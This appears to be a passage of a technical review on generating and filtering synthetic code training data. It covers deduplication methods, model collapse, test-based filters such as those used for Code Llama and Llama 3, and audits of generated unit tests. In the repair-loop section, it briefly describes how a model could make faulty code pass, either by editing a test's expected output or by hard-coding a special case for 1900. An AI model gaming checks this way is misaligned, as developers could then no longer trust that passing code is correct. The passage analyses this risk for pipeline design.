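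Copies distort training because fine-tuning adds up the loss over all examples. A task that appears 50 times has about 50 times the influence of a task that appears once, even if it is no more important. The developer has also paid to generate and test the 49 extra copies.

To measure the effect of near-copies, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025, *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*) had a model write questions and answers about long documents, then replaced a growing share of these with paraphrases of other questions, keeping the number of examples the same. The fewer paraphrases the data contained, the better the models fine-tuned on it predicted real answers. But in further experiments with different amounts of data, a model with only 124 million parameters did worse as the questions became more varied. Zhu and colleagues think that small models already struggle with long documents, and that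 varied questions make the data even harder for them to fit.

### Finding the copies

The simplest method is exact matching, which deletes an example if its text is identical to another's. It is fast and can remove many examples. Llama 2 wrote 62,000 questions for Code Llama, and about 10,000 of them were exact copies. But exact matching misses copies that differ by even one word.

A looser method compares word sequences of a fixed length, called n-grams. The instruction "Write a function that returns the sum of a list" has ten words and eight three-word sequences, from "Write a function" to "of a list". Replacing "sum" with "product" changes the three sequences that contain that word, but the other five still match. With five-word sequences, only two of six match. The developer has to choose the sequence length and the share of matching sequences at which two examples count as duplicates.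 The pipeline behind OpenCodeInstruct uses n-grams to remove duplicate instructions. N-grams suit a dataset of millions of examples because a program can look sequences up in an index instead of comparing every pair of texts.

Self-Instruct uses ROUGE-L, a score that researchers devised for comparing machine-written summaries with human-written ones. It relies on the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. Write LCS(A, B) for the number of words in that series, and a and b for the number of words in each text. In its usual form, the score is

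ROUGE-L(A, B) = 2 × LCS(A, B) / (a + b)

Identical texts score 1, and texts with no words in common score 0. Wang and colleagues added a new instruction to the pool only if its score with every existing instruction was below 0.7.

The instructions about the sum and the product of a list share nine of their ten words in order, so their score is 2 × 9 / (10 + 10) = 0.9. The filter would discard the second as a duplicate, although adding and multiplying are different tasks. The first instruction has no words in common with "Add up all numbers in an array", which has seven words, so their score is 2 × 0 / (10 + 7) = 0. The filter would keep both, although they set practically the same task. A different threshold cannot correct both errors, because the pair with different tasks scores higher than the pair with the same task.

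Embeddings are an attempt to compare meaning instead of words. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and its training places texts with related meanings close together. The usual measure of closeness between two vectors u and v is their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and around 0 if they are unrelated. "Add up all numbers in an array" should score high against the first instruction even though they share no words. But the instruction with "product" will probably score high too, because it describes nearly the same task.

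Choosing a similarity threshold for embeddings is also hard. Answers to unrelated prompts typically have a similarity of about 0.11, according to Schaeffer and colleagues. When they compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, the median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. A filter that treated everything above 0.8 as a duplicate would therefore delete many answers that share little except their subject.

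In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared such scores with human judgement. Eight people rated 90 pairs of chatbot answers for similarity in meaning. On a scale where 1 would mean the same ranking, the correlation with these ratings was 0.417 for embedding similarity, 0.525 for ROUGE-L, and 0.606 for a method that split the answers into sentences and matched these by their embeddings. With only 90 pairs, the order of the three methods is uncertain, and the results may differ for short programming instructions. Still, a single embedding score for a whole text is only a rough guide to similarity in meaning.

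### Starting from real code

Since every removal method makes mistakes, developers also try to generate fewer copies. In *Magicoder*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) did this with a method called OSS-Instruct, which they developed in response to datasets such as Code Alpaca that grow out of a few tasks. They took 80,000 files of open-source code, half in Python and the rest in eight other languages, and cut a random piece of 1 to 15 lines from each. They then gave ChatGPT one piece at a time and asked it to write a programming problem inspired by the piece, along with a solution. A comment that read only "Set degrees" led to a problem about representing temperatures.

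Because each prompt contains a different snippet, the method does not need random sampling for variety. Wei and colleagues had ChatGPT choose the most likely token at every step. They then removed identical examples and examples that shared a snippet, leaving about 75,000.

Wei and colleagues also checked how closely OSS-Instruct and two other datasets resembled HumanEval. OSS-Instruct had the lowest average similarity and Code Alpaca the highest. So OSS-Instruct probably did not raise scores just by imitating the benchmark, but the comparison does not measure how much the examples repeat one another. For SelfCodeAlign, a later project, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a model on 74,000 OSS-Instruct examples and another on 74,000 examples from Evol-Instruct, which rewrites existing tasks to make them harder. The first solved 61.6% of HumanEval+ and the second 59.1%, a difference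 of four problems out of 164.

A developer who needs millions of examples can run out of real code snippets. *OpenCodeInstruct* ran OSS-Instruct three times over the same 1.43 million Python functions to get 4 million examples. A Qwen model fine-tuned on these solved 73.8% of HumanEval+. The same base model solved 83.2% when fine-tuned instead on 4 million examples from the paper's own dataset, for which a model had altered and combined existing tasks. Reusing the same functions may explain part of the gap, but the two pipelines also differ in other ways.

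SelfCodeAlign adds a step between the snippet and the task. The model first lists the programming concepts in the snippet, such as pattern matching or data type conversion. It then uses these concepts, with a randomly chosen difficulty and type of program, to write a task. The snippets are Python functions with written descriptions. The developers started with 5 million and kept 250,000 after removing near-duplicates, benchmark problems, and functions that had poor descriptions or failed an automatic check of data types.

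To test the concepts and the choice of snippets separately, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the model CodeQwen1.5-7B on three versions of the data.

| Snippets | Steps | Pass@1 on HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered functions | Snippet → task | 59.8 |
| Random code | Snippet → concepts → task | 64.0 |
| Filtered functions | Snippet → concepts → task | 65.2 |

Listing the concepts first raised the score by 5.4 points, or nine problems. Wei and colleagues attribute the gain to better tasks, not to fewer copies. They argue that a raw snippet is unusual in a prompt and distracts the model, whereas a list of concepts leads to more natural tasks. Random code produced more varied concepts than the filtered functions did, but they fitted together less well. The score was also two problems lower, a difference that may be due to chance.

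Zhu and colleagues found clearer evidence that variety is not enough. They had a model write short stories on more and more topics, until the stories were more varied than a human-written collection. Models fine-tuned on the more varied sets were better at predicting human-written stories, but never as good as models trained on human-written ones. The generated stories also differed in length from the human-written ones and were statistically far from them.

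### Model collapse

Repetition becomes more serious when developers train each new model on the previous model's output for several rounds. This can cause model collapse, a gradual loss of quality and variety that starts with rare cases. Suppose one training example in a thousand is about leap years, and a model reproduces the proportions in its training data perfectly. If it writes a thousand examples, there is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none of them is about leap years. A model trained only on those examples can't learn about leap years, and neither can its successors. After five rounds, the chance that leap years have disappeared is about 73%. Real models also produce their most likely outputs disproportionately often, which speeds up the loss.

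In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of decline when they repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B on synthetic text modelled on Wikipedia articles. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, rose with each of five successive models.

The obvious remedy is to keep the real data in the training set, so that leap years cannot disappear from it. Luo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gerstgrasser and colleagues in which the error stayed within a limit when synthetic data was added to the real data instead of replacing it. But Zhu and colleagues cite Dohmatob and colleagues, who found that even 1% of synthetic data can lead to collapse. The two findings may be compatible, since an error can stop growing and still remain higher than with real data alone.

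Zhu and colleagues' results also depend on whether synthetic data replaces real data or adds to it. When they replaced 10% of the real examples with generated ones, the models' predictions got worse. When they added generated questions to a set of only 2,204 real questions about documents, predictions improved, although one model got worse again once generated questions made up about 80% of the data. Adding generated stories to 2,000 real ones hurt performance, probably because the generated stories differed so much from the real ones.

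### Five rounds with outside answers

In their main experiment, from July 2026, Luo and colleagues studied instruction tuning on maths and science questions. In each of five rounds, they added 500 model-written questions to the human-written data and the questions from earlier rounds, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the whole set. For every method compared, a stronger outside model, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, checked the answers and put them in a standard form.

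The experiment therefore doesn't test self-labelling. The outside check stops most wrong answers from building up over the rounds, and the human data keeps rare cases in the training set. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this setup largely rules out a dramatic collapse, and that gpt-5-mini passes on some of its ability through the answers. But because all the synthetic methods had the same help with answers, their questions are easier to compare.

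Training with questions generated by the Self-Instruct method improved the scores of all five models in the experiment, but slightly less than training on the human data alone. Each model's average score was 0.5 to 0.9 points lower.

After training on accumulated synthetic data, Llama-3-8B got better at school maths problems about money and data, where it was already strong, and worse at algebra and scheduling, where it was weak. These estimates are rough because a language model labelled the skills each question required. But the pattern makes sense if a model mostly generates the kinds of questions it already answers well.

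Luo and colleagues' own method, KITE, counters this by asking for questions on the weak skills. It also multiplies each token's probability by r^0.75, where r is the token's rank, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. Before rescaling, this raises the probability of the second most likely token by a factor of 1.7 and that of the tenth by a factor of 5.6. From 2,000 candidate questions, KITE selects 500 on which the model's own answers disagree moderately, leaving out those that seem too easy or too hard.

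All five models scored 0.7 to 1.0 points higher with KITE than with human data alone. Llama-3-8B's average fell by 2.0 points when the researchers left out the focus on weak skills, but by only 0.3 when they left out the change to the token probabilities. Raising the temperature had made the wording more varied without reliably producing more useful questions. In this experiment, targeting weak skills helped more than adding randomness.

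### How alike different models are

A developer could also have several models write the data, but this helps only if they write different things. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models each answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

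Schaeffer and colleagues object that answers to the same request are bound to resemble each other, and that a similarity of 0.7 is normal even when the ideas differ. They accept that some of the effect is real, because pairs in the *Artificial Hivemind* data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas in their own data. But Jiang and colleagues did not collect human answers to the same requests, so it is unclear how repetitive the models are compared with people.

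Qiu and colleagues looked at content and wording separately in 18 models released between 2024 and 2026. The models' answers had similar overall meaning but different vocabulary, and they differed most in how they began and ended. Over those years, individual models became more repetitive on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. Different models grew further apart on 14 of 21, although their embeddings moved closer together.

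These studies concern open-ended requests, not programming tasks. If the same holds for code, a second model will add more variety in wording than in ideas, and filters based on word overlap will miss many of the resulting near-copies. Changing the prompt may help more, since Schaeffer and colleagues found that it reliably made the models' answers more varied. Even when simply asked for a metaphor about time, the models produced many alternatives to the river, though most of the rare ones came from five models that tended to list suggestions.

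## The test filter, step by step

Nadăs and colleagues point out that code, unlike most text, has a strict syntax and does something definite when it runs. A test filter uses these properties to decide which synthetic pairs to keep.

### Code Llama's recipe

In 2023, Rozière and colleagues used a test filter to make training data for Code Llama. Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) generated the questions. The smallest Code Llama model (7 billion parameters) generated both the tests and the solutions.

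1. The developers prompted Llama 2 to write interview-style programming questions, 50 at a time, on varied subjects and of easy or medium difficulty. A single Python function had to be enough to solve each one. This gave 62,000 questions.
2. A program deleted exact duplicates, which left about 52,000 questions. Doing this first saved the work of writing and testing some 100,000 solutions to repeated questions.
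3. Code Llama wrote five tests for each question. The prompt included a finished example to show the format.
4. Code Llama wrote ten solutions to each question. Its prompt contained the question and one of the five tests, picked at random, so that the model could work out the function's name and inputs. The other four tests stayed hidden.
5. A program ran the tests on the ten solutions. Pipelines normally do this in a sandbox with a time limit, because a faulty loop may never end.
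6. The first solution that passed the tests went into the dataset, along with its question and tests. If none passed, the developers dropped the question.

About 14,000 triplets of question, tests and solution remained, covering 27% of the 52,000 questions. The model had written about 520,000 solutions, so one in 37 ended up in the data.

Rozière and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computing, ten solutions from the small model worked better than fewer solutions from a 34-billion-parameter model. Suppose each of the small model's attempts has an independent 10% chance of passing the tests. The chance that at least one of ten passes is then 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the larger model needs five times as much computing per attempt, it can make only two attempts, and each would need a 41% chance of passing to match that.

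Extra attempts also make it more likely that some wrong code will pass the tests. If each wrong solution has a 3% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten wrong solutions passes is 26%.

### The rule in symbols

Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, write the filter as a formula. Let p be a question, T its set of tests, and s one of the candidate solutions. Then

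V(s; T) = (number of tests in T that s passes) / (number of tests in T)

and the filter keeps the pair (p, s) if

V(s; T) ≥ τ

The pass threshold τ is the share of tests that a solution must pass. Developers typically set τ = 1, so a solution must pass every test. A lower threshold allows some failures, which can make sense if the tests may be wrong.

The effect of a threshold depends on the number of tests. With five tests, V can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, so thresholds of 0.7 and 0.8 both require four passes. With three tests, a threshold of 0.7 requires three passes, because two out of three is 0.67.

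The rule, as Gureja and colleagues write it, keeps every solution that reaches the threshold, so a question can appear in the data several times with different solutions. Code Llama's developers kept one solution per question.

Developers can also use test results without building a fixed dataset from them. In *X-Coder*, the generated tests mainly provide rewards for reinforcement learning.

### A leap-year function

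Suppose a question asks for a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. The correct rule is that years divisible by 4 are leap years, except that a year divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. The year 2000 was therefore a leap year, but 1900 was not. A model writes this function, and the pipeline has four tests for it:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0

assert is_leap(2024) == True
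assert is_leap(2023) == False
assert is_leap(2000) == True
assert is_leap(1900) == False
```

The expression `year % 4` gives the remainder after division by 4. The function leaves out the rule about centuries, but it still passes the first three tests, including the one for 2000, because 2000 is a leap year under both the correct rule and the simplified one. It fails the last test because it returns True for 1900, which was not a leap year.

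The function passes three of the four tests, so V = 0.75. A filter with τ = 1 drops it, and a filter with τ = 0.7 keeps it. To calculate V, the filter has to run each test separately, because Python stops at the first assertion that fails. With τ = 1, the filter can also stop at the first failure, because one failed test is enough to drop the function.

If the pipeline had only the first three tests, V would be 1 and the function would enter the dataset. This would be a false pass, where the filter keeps wrong code. The opposite mistake is a false rejection, where the filter drops correct code.

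Adding tests helps only if some of them use inputs that expose the error. The function is wrong about three of any 400 consecutive years, so a test on a randomly chosen year would catch the error less than 1% of the time. A hundred such tests would still miss it 47% of the time. A single test on 1900 would catch it, if the test's expected output is correct.

The example also shows why Code Llama's developers hid most of the tests from the model that wrote the solutions. A model given only the test for 2024 could pass it with a function that returns True for every year, but that function would fail the hidden test for 2023.

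### Questions with no passing solution

About 38,000 of Code Llama's 52,000 questions dropped out because none of the ten solutions passed. There are several possible reasons.

Some questions may be too hard for the model. The filter removes these, leaving only questions that a model with 7 billion parameters could already solve at least once in ten attempts.

The question may also be unclear. One of Llama 2's questions required a function that finds the valleys in a list of integers, but did not specify whether a low number at the end of the list counts as a valley, or how to treat two equal low numbers in a row. If the model makes one choice when it writes the tests and another when it writes the solutions, reasonable code will fail. The visible test can resolve the ambiguity only if it covers the unclear case.

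Even the finished example in Code Llama's prompts is unclear in this way. It asks for the unique elements of a list, and the solution turns the list into a set, a Python data type that has no repeated elements but doesn't preserve order. The solution passes the test in the prompt, where the expected result is 1, 2, 3. But given the list 3, 1, the solution would return 1, 3 in standard Python, and a test that expected 3, 1 would fail. The question doesn't mention order, so neither the solution nor such a test is clearly wrong.

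Finally, the tests may be wrong. With τ = 1, a single wrong expected output rejects every correct solution. Tests that call the function by the wrong name reject every solution, because the program stops with an error before comparing any results.

In all of these cases, the filter shows only that no solution passed. Dropping the question is reasonable when new ones are easy to generate, but a developer who wanted to save it would need to know why the solutions failed. A hard question needs more attempts or a stronger model, an unclear one needs rewriting, and bad tests need replacing. The pattern of failures gives some indication of the cause. If most solutions produce the same output and fail the same test, the test or the question is probably the problem. If they all fail in different ways, the question is more likely to be too hard.

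### Puzzles that contain their own test

A year before Code Llama, *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better* (Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai, 2022) avoided mismatches between questions and tests by using programming puzzles, in which the test is the question. A puzzle is a Python function, f, that returns True if it receives a right answer, and a solution is another function, g, that returns such an answer. In one puzzle, f returns True for a number if adding 50,000 to it gives 174,653, and the solution returns 174,653 − 50,000.

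The researchers showed a model a random selection from 155 existing puzzles and had it continue with new ones. They then removed duplicates, puzzles that were not valid Python, puzzles that asked for an unsuitable type of answer, and trivial puzzles. A puzzle with a whole-number answer, for example, counted as trivial if any number from −10 to 100 solved it. These steps removed about half of the puzzles.

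The model made 128 attempts at each remaining puzzle, and the Python interpreter ran each attempt with a time limit of one second. If more than eight different solutions were correct, the researchers kept the eight shortest. They used four models to build four datasets of a million puzzle-solution pairs each. The three smaller models, from the GPT-Neo family, produced so many invalid pairs at first that the researchers collected only 25,000 from each. Fine-tuning on these pairs made the models accurate enough to generate the full million.

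A puzzle has no separate expected output that could be wrong. If f accepts the answer, the solution is correct by definition, although the puzzle may still be pointless. But Wei and colleagues object that the method does not extend to real tasks, which people describe in ordinary language. Somebody has to translate those descriptions into tests and may make mistakes in doing so.

### Tests written with each solution

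In SelfCodeAlign, Wei and colleagues have the model write several responses to each task, each followed by tests for that response. The pipeline runs every response on its own tests in a sandbox, discards the responses that fail, and picks one of the rest at random.

Picking a passing solution at random is much like taking the first one that passes, as Code Llama's developers did, because the order in which a model generates its samples carries no information about their quality. Keeping the shortest solutions, as Haluptzok and colleagues did, does favor one kind of solution, and it teaches the model to write short code.

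More importantly, Code Llama's ten solutions to a question are all run against the same five tests, which the model writes from the question alone. SelfCodeAlign uses separate tests for each response, so one response may get easier tests than another. The model also has its response in context when it writes the tests, so it can repeat a mistake in both. For example, a model that has just written `year % 4 == 0` to check for leap years may well write a test that expects True for 1900, which was not a leap year.

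On the other hand, one bad set of tests in SelfCodeAlign spoils only one response, whereas in Code Llama's recipe it can spoil the whole question. SelfCodeAlign's tests are also more likely to use the right function name and to match the response's interpretation of an unclear question.

Sampling several responses per task leaves more tasks in the dataset after filtering. In an experiment by Wei and colleagues with about 27,700 tasks, 24.1% of randomly chosen responses passed their own tests. When the researchers chose only responses that passed, 15,600 tasks (56%) remained.

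*Increasing LLM Coding Capabilities through Diverse Synthetic Coding Tasks* (Abed, Lukic and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method with three attempts per task. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters turns contest problems and programming material from the web into clear instructions. For each instruction, it writes step-by-step reasoning and three solutions, each with its own tests. The solutions run in isolated containers that limit running time, memory and external calls. The pipeline keeps the first solution that passes all its tests, together with those tests, and drops the task if none passes. Abed and colleagues argue that three attempts make it much less likely that a good problem will be lost because of one poor answer.

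The pipeline then generates more tasks by combining or altering existing ones. These go through the same test filter, and then a model judge checks that the code solves the task and agrees with the reasoning. The final dataset has nearly 800,000 examples.

### Repair after a failure

A pipeline can also return a failed solution to the model for correction, as Meta did for Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters improved significantly when trained on data from a larger, more capable model, but training the 405-billion-parameter version on its own generated data did not help and could even make it worse. Meta therefore used the results of automatic checks to correct the model's answers, a method it calls execution feedback.

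1. The model wrote programming problems inspired by random snippets of code, the method that Magicoder had introduced.
2. It solved each problem in a given programming language. The prompt included general rules of good programming and asked the model to explain its thinking in comments, which are notes in the code that the computer ignores.
3. A parser and a linter examined the code without running it. A parser checks that the text follows the grammar of the programming language. A linter looks for likely mistakes, such as a variable that the program uses before giving it a value.
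4. The model wrote unit tests, and the pipeline ran them with the solution in a container, which is a kind of sandbox.
5. If any check failed, the model received the problem, its faulty solution and the error messages, and tried again.
6. Only dialogues that passed every check went into the training data.

This produced about a million dialogues. The developers repeated the process over several rounds, each time using the improved model to generate the next batch.

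About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after correction. After a failed test, the model could change either the code or the test, and the 20% figure does not separate the two. Changing the test is right if its expected output is wrong, but it can also let faulty code pass. For example, the model could make the faulty leap-year function pass by changing the expected result for 1900 from False to True.

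A more recent pipeline, *Selective Left-Shift* (2026), uses repair to make training data for programming languages with little existing code. The pipeline runs a solution in a sandbox and reports any failure to the model, including the output the code produced. It repeats this until all tests pass or the model reaches a maximum number of attempts. Only the final, successful solutions go into the data. Other systems run a similar loop whenever a user asks for code, but here the developers run it once, in advance, and train the model on the results.

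Repair can be more efficient than starting again, because the model can use the error message to find the mistake. Gureja and colleagues also allow further attempts with feedback on hard problems. But feedback from a failed test can reveal the test. If the model learns that its leap-year function failed for 1900, it can correct the rule, or add a line that returns False for 1900 and leave the function wrong for 1800. Both versions pass the four tests. Code Llama's recipe guards against this by keeping most of the tests hidden. A pipeline with repair would need to hold back some tests for a final check.

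### What each level of checking catches

These pipelines combine checks of increasing strength. The table applies them to the leap-year function.

| Check | What it catches | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Text that is not valid code | A missing colon after `def is_leap(year)` | Misspelt names, crashes and wrong results |
| Running without error | Crashes and, with a time limit, endless loops | `yaer` instead of `year` inside the function | Wrong results |
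| Matching expected outputs | Wrong results for the tested inputs | True for 1900, if a test covers that year | Wrong results for other inputs, and mistakes that the tests share |

The second check works only if the program calls the function. Python does not look up the names inside a function until the function runs, so a file that only defines `is_leap` runs without error even if the function contains the typo `yaer`. A linter can find this mistake without running the code, which is one reason to use static checks as well as tests.

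The first two levels do much of the filtering in Liu, Gong and colleagues' *PrivCode++* (2026), which generates synthetic code from sensitive data without revealing the originals. Of 50,000 generated examples, 17,190 (34.4%) failed to compile or stopped with an error. The model that wrote them was trained with random noise added for privacy, so an ordinary model would probably do better. The failure rate also depends heavily on the method, rising to 93.6% when the researchers removed the component that guides generation.

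Passing the first two levels is weak evidence that code is correct. The faulty leap-year function is valid Python and never crashes when given a whole number, so only comparing its output with an expected output can reveal the error.

### What no test catches

An unclear question can pass the filter as easily as fail it. If the model interprets "valleys" the same way in the tests and the solution, the solution passes, though another reader might interpret the word differently. The model then learns to choose one interpretation without mentioning that the question was ambiguous.

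Duplicates also pass the tests, so a pipeline has to remove them separately. Abed and colleagues compare instructions by their embeddings and flag pairs with a similarity above 0.90. A second model then decides whether the two tasks are the same.

A wrong explanation attached to correct code is harder to deal with. Suppose a model writes a correct leap-year function and adds the comment that every year divisible by 4 is a leap year. Python ignores the comment, so the code passes every test. But fine-tuning uses the whole answer, including the comment, so it teaches the model the false rule along with the correct code. This could easily happen in the pipelines for Llama 3 and *Selective Left-Shift*, since both ask the model to put its reasoning in comments.

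For explanations and documentation, Meta's developers used backtranslation. Llama 3 explained a piece of existing code, then tried to recreate the code from its explanation alone. It scored how closely the result matched the original, and the developers kept the highest-scoring examples. They generated about 1.2 million dialogues this way.

*PrivCode++* includes a similar check in the other direction. An outside model describes each piece of code in words, and the pipeline compares this description with the instruction. The check removed 2,955 examples that had run without error, or 5.9% of the original 50,000.

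Both methods can miss errors. A model given the false explanation of leap years may still write the correct function, because it learned the rule in earlier training. The explanation would then appear accurate. In Llama 3's case, a model also judges the match, so this check also has the weaknesses of model judges.

Some answers to users' prompts contain code that can't run on its own, such as an outline of a program in informal notation or a change to a few lines of a larger program. Meta's developers couldn't test this code by running it, so they used earlier versions of Llama 3 to judge it. These models could give each answer one point for correctness and one for style, and the developers kept only the answers that received both.

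## When the generated tests are wrong or incomplete

A model that writes unit tests may choose inputs that don't expose a mistake in the code, or write an expected output that correct code would never produce. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 178 publications and finds that feedback from compilers and test runs helps make generated tests executable. Getting the expected outputs right and making the tests detect faults remain open problems.

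Suppose a question asks for the numbers that occur exactly once in a list. A model misreads this as a request to remove repeats, and writes a function and two tests:

```python
def only_once(numbers):
    return list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))

assert only_once([4, 5, 6]) == [4, 5, 6]
assert only_once([1, 2, 2, 3]) == [1, 2, 3]
```

The function keeps the first copy of each number, so it turns 1, 2, 2, 3 into 1, 2, 3. The right answer is 1, 3, because 2 occurs twice. The first test is correct, but its list has no repeats, so correct and incorrect functions both pass it. The second test's list has a repeat, but its expected output is wrong, so the incorrect function passes and a correct one would fail.

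Inputs missing from the tests cause only false passes. A wrong expected output usually causes false rejections, and it helps wrong code pass only if the code contains a matching mistake.

### How much of the kept code is correct

Let c be the share of solutions that are correct before filtering, a the pass rate of correct code, and b the pass rate of wrong code. Correct code that passes then makes up ca of all solutions, and wrong code that passes makes up (1 − c)b. The filter keeps both, so

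share of kept code that is correct = ca / (ca + (1 − c)b)

With c = 0.5, a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, a set of 100 solutions has 50 correct ones, of which 30 pass, and 50 wrong ones, of which 10 pass. The filter keeps 40 solutions, and 30 of them (75%) are correct, compared with 50% before filtering. But it also drops 20 of the 50 correct solutions (40%).

The improvement depends on the ratio of a to b. Here a is three times b, so the filter raises the number of correct solutions per wrong one from one to three. If a and b are equal, the filter discards code without improving the rest, and if b is larger than a, it makes the data worse.

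Adding tests lowers the pass rates of both correct and wrong code. Suppose each test has a 30% chance of exposing wrong code and a 5% chance of having a wrong expected output, all independently. If code must pass every test (τ = 1), 77% of correct code passes five tests (0.95⁵), as does at most 17% of wrong code (0.7⁵). With ten tests, the figures are 60% and 3%. If half the solutions are correct, going from five tests to ten raises the share of kept code that is correct from 82% to 95%, but it also raises the share of correct code lost from 23% to 40%.

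Adding generated tests can make the filter worse. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes running added generated tests on solutions already known to be correct or wrong. For two of the problems, the added tests rejected many correct solutions, which lowered a in the formula, but they rejected none of the wrong ones that the original tests had missed, so b stayed the same.

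Published error rates can be hard to compare because some give the share of wrong code that passes the tests, while others give the share of passing code that is wrong. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) submitted 216 repaired programs that had passed their unit tests to the contest site LeetCode, whose fuller tests rejected four, or 1.85%. This is a share of passing code, so it depends on c as well as on the tests. The models were fixing programs that were already nearly correct, so c was probably high. With c = 0.9, even the filter with a = 0.6 and b = 0.2 would leave only about 4% wrong code in the data.

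### Expert tests for 300 samples

An audit that Gureja and colleagues published in September 2025 comes closest to measuring these rates for generated tests in a real training pipeline. They took 300 Python samples from their pipeline, 200 that had passed the generated tests and 100 that had failed. The tests came from their simplest prompt, which shows the model only the question.

Junior programming experts judged whether each set of tests was correct and complete. They then wrote more tests for edge cases and error handling without seeing the solution. Two senior experts reviewed these tests, fixed some and added others. The researchers then ran every solution on the generated tests and on those from both the junior and senior experts.

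Experts found no mistakes in about three quarters of the generated test sets. Only 21% of all the sets were both correct and complete, and another 53.6% were correct but missed some cases.

To compare the verdicts, Gureja and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two checkers for the agreement they would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of solutions on which the two checkers agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Two checkers that each approve a random half of the solutions would agree on 50% of them. If they agree on 75%, κ is (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. Full agreement gives a κ of 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

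Agreement between the generated tests and the experts' tests was low (κ = 0.07). It was barely higher (κ = 0.09) for samples whose generated tests the experts had confirmed as correct, which suggests that wrong expected outputs were not the main source of disagreement. Agreement between the junior and senior experts' tests was much higher (κ = 0.77), but the senior experts had started from the junior experts' work.

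Of the samples the generated tests rejected, 49% passed the junior experts' tests. If those tests are a fair standard, about half of the code the filter discarded was good.

Roughly 57% of the accepted samples passed the experts' tests, about eight percentage points more than the rejected samples. This estimate is calculated from the 200 accepted and 100 rejected samples, the κ of 0.07, and the 49% pass rate among the rejected samples. It treats the two groups of experts as interchangeable.

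The experts' standard may be too strict in places. They wrote tests for error handling, and a solution can fail one because the question never said how to handle bad input. The 49% also comes from only 100 samples, so the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower. Gureja and colleagues did not audit the tests from their more demanding prompts, which produced better training data.

### Missing cases

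Newer models write far fewer wrong expected outputs, but they still leave out many cases. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents (models that can edit files and run programs) detailed descriptions of 165 open-source applications. The agents had to write a complete set of tests from each description without seeing the code. The researchers then ran the tests on the real application and on an average of 74 mutants, which are copies with one deliberate fault each.

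Tests should pass on the real application, and on average 88% of the agents' tests did. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, reached 96%, but its tests caught only 55.5% of the mutants. GPT-6 Astra caught 50.1%, and the other four agents caught fewer than 40%. One mutant ignored the second file path given to a command that had to accept several. Claude Opus 5 caught this fault with a test that used two paths, while GPT-5.6 Sol missed it because it tested only one.

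The agents could interpret the descriptions well enough to write the applications themselves, and their programs passed up to 93% of the reference tests. Letting them run the real application while they wrote tests did not improve their test-writing scores. From these results, Egashira and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in choosing what to test. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, wrote only about a fifth as many tests as the reference sets contained.

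These applications are much larger than the single functions in most synthetic datasets. Each mutant also breaks just one requirement, which makes it harder to catch than code with several mistakes. A test filter for short functions should therefore miss less faulty code.

Even when 96% of tests are valid, a filter that requires code to pass every test (τ = 1) can reject correct code for more than half of the questions. If each question has 20 tests, and each test has an independent 96% chance of being valid, all 20 are valid for only 44% of questions (0.96²⁰).

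Developers often judge tests by their coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, but coverage doesn't reliably show whether tests are wrong or incomplete. A test can run a line that contains a mistake but use an input for which the mistake doesn't change the result. It can also run every line and compare the result with a wrong expected output. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) examined 14,320 generated tests and attributed 15.6% of the failures to wrong expected outputs. Coverage tools can't detect these errors because they may still count the lines that ran before the assertion failed.

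In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) studied a case where the generated tests were incomplete but rarely wrong. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small services from precise descriptions, five times each, along with its own tests. All 15 programs were correct, and only 0.6% of the tests had wrong expected outputs. The researchers then ran the tests on versions of the services with 46 planted faults, and the tests caught 85% of these on average.

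One of the services had to recognise a repeated payment request from the same user, even if the user had logged in again in the meantime. The model implemented this correctly in every run but never tested it. Its tests therefore missed a planted fault that made the service recognise repeats only within one login session.

In the same study, a bug in the program that ran the tests also caused false rejections. The researchers had other runs of a model write tests for the services, and at first they counted 323 of these tests as invalid. Of those, 282 had crashed because they needed arguments and the program called every test function without any. A pipeline with this kind of bug would throw away correct code, and the developer would see only a low pass rate.

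Code can also satisfy a set of tests without solving the task that the tests are meant to check.

### Common-mode failure

When a model writes both the code and the tests, a misunderstanding of the question can make both wrong in the same way, so the tests may miss the error. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one cause disables two parts of a system at once, as when a power cut stops both a pump and its backup. Sion and April apply the idea to coding agents and cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who found that independently written versions of a program still failed in correlated ways.

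For example, the model misread "exactly once" when it wrote the `only_once` function, then repeated the mistake in the second test.

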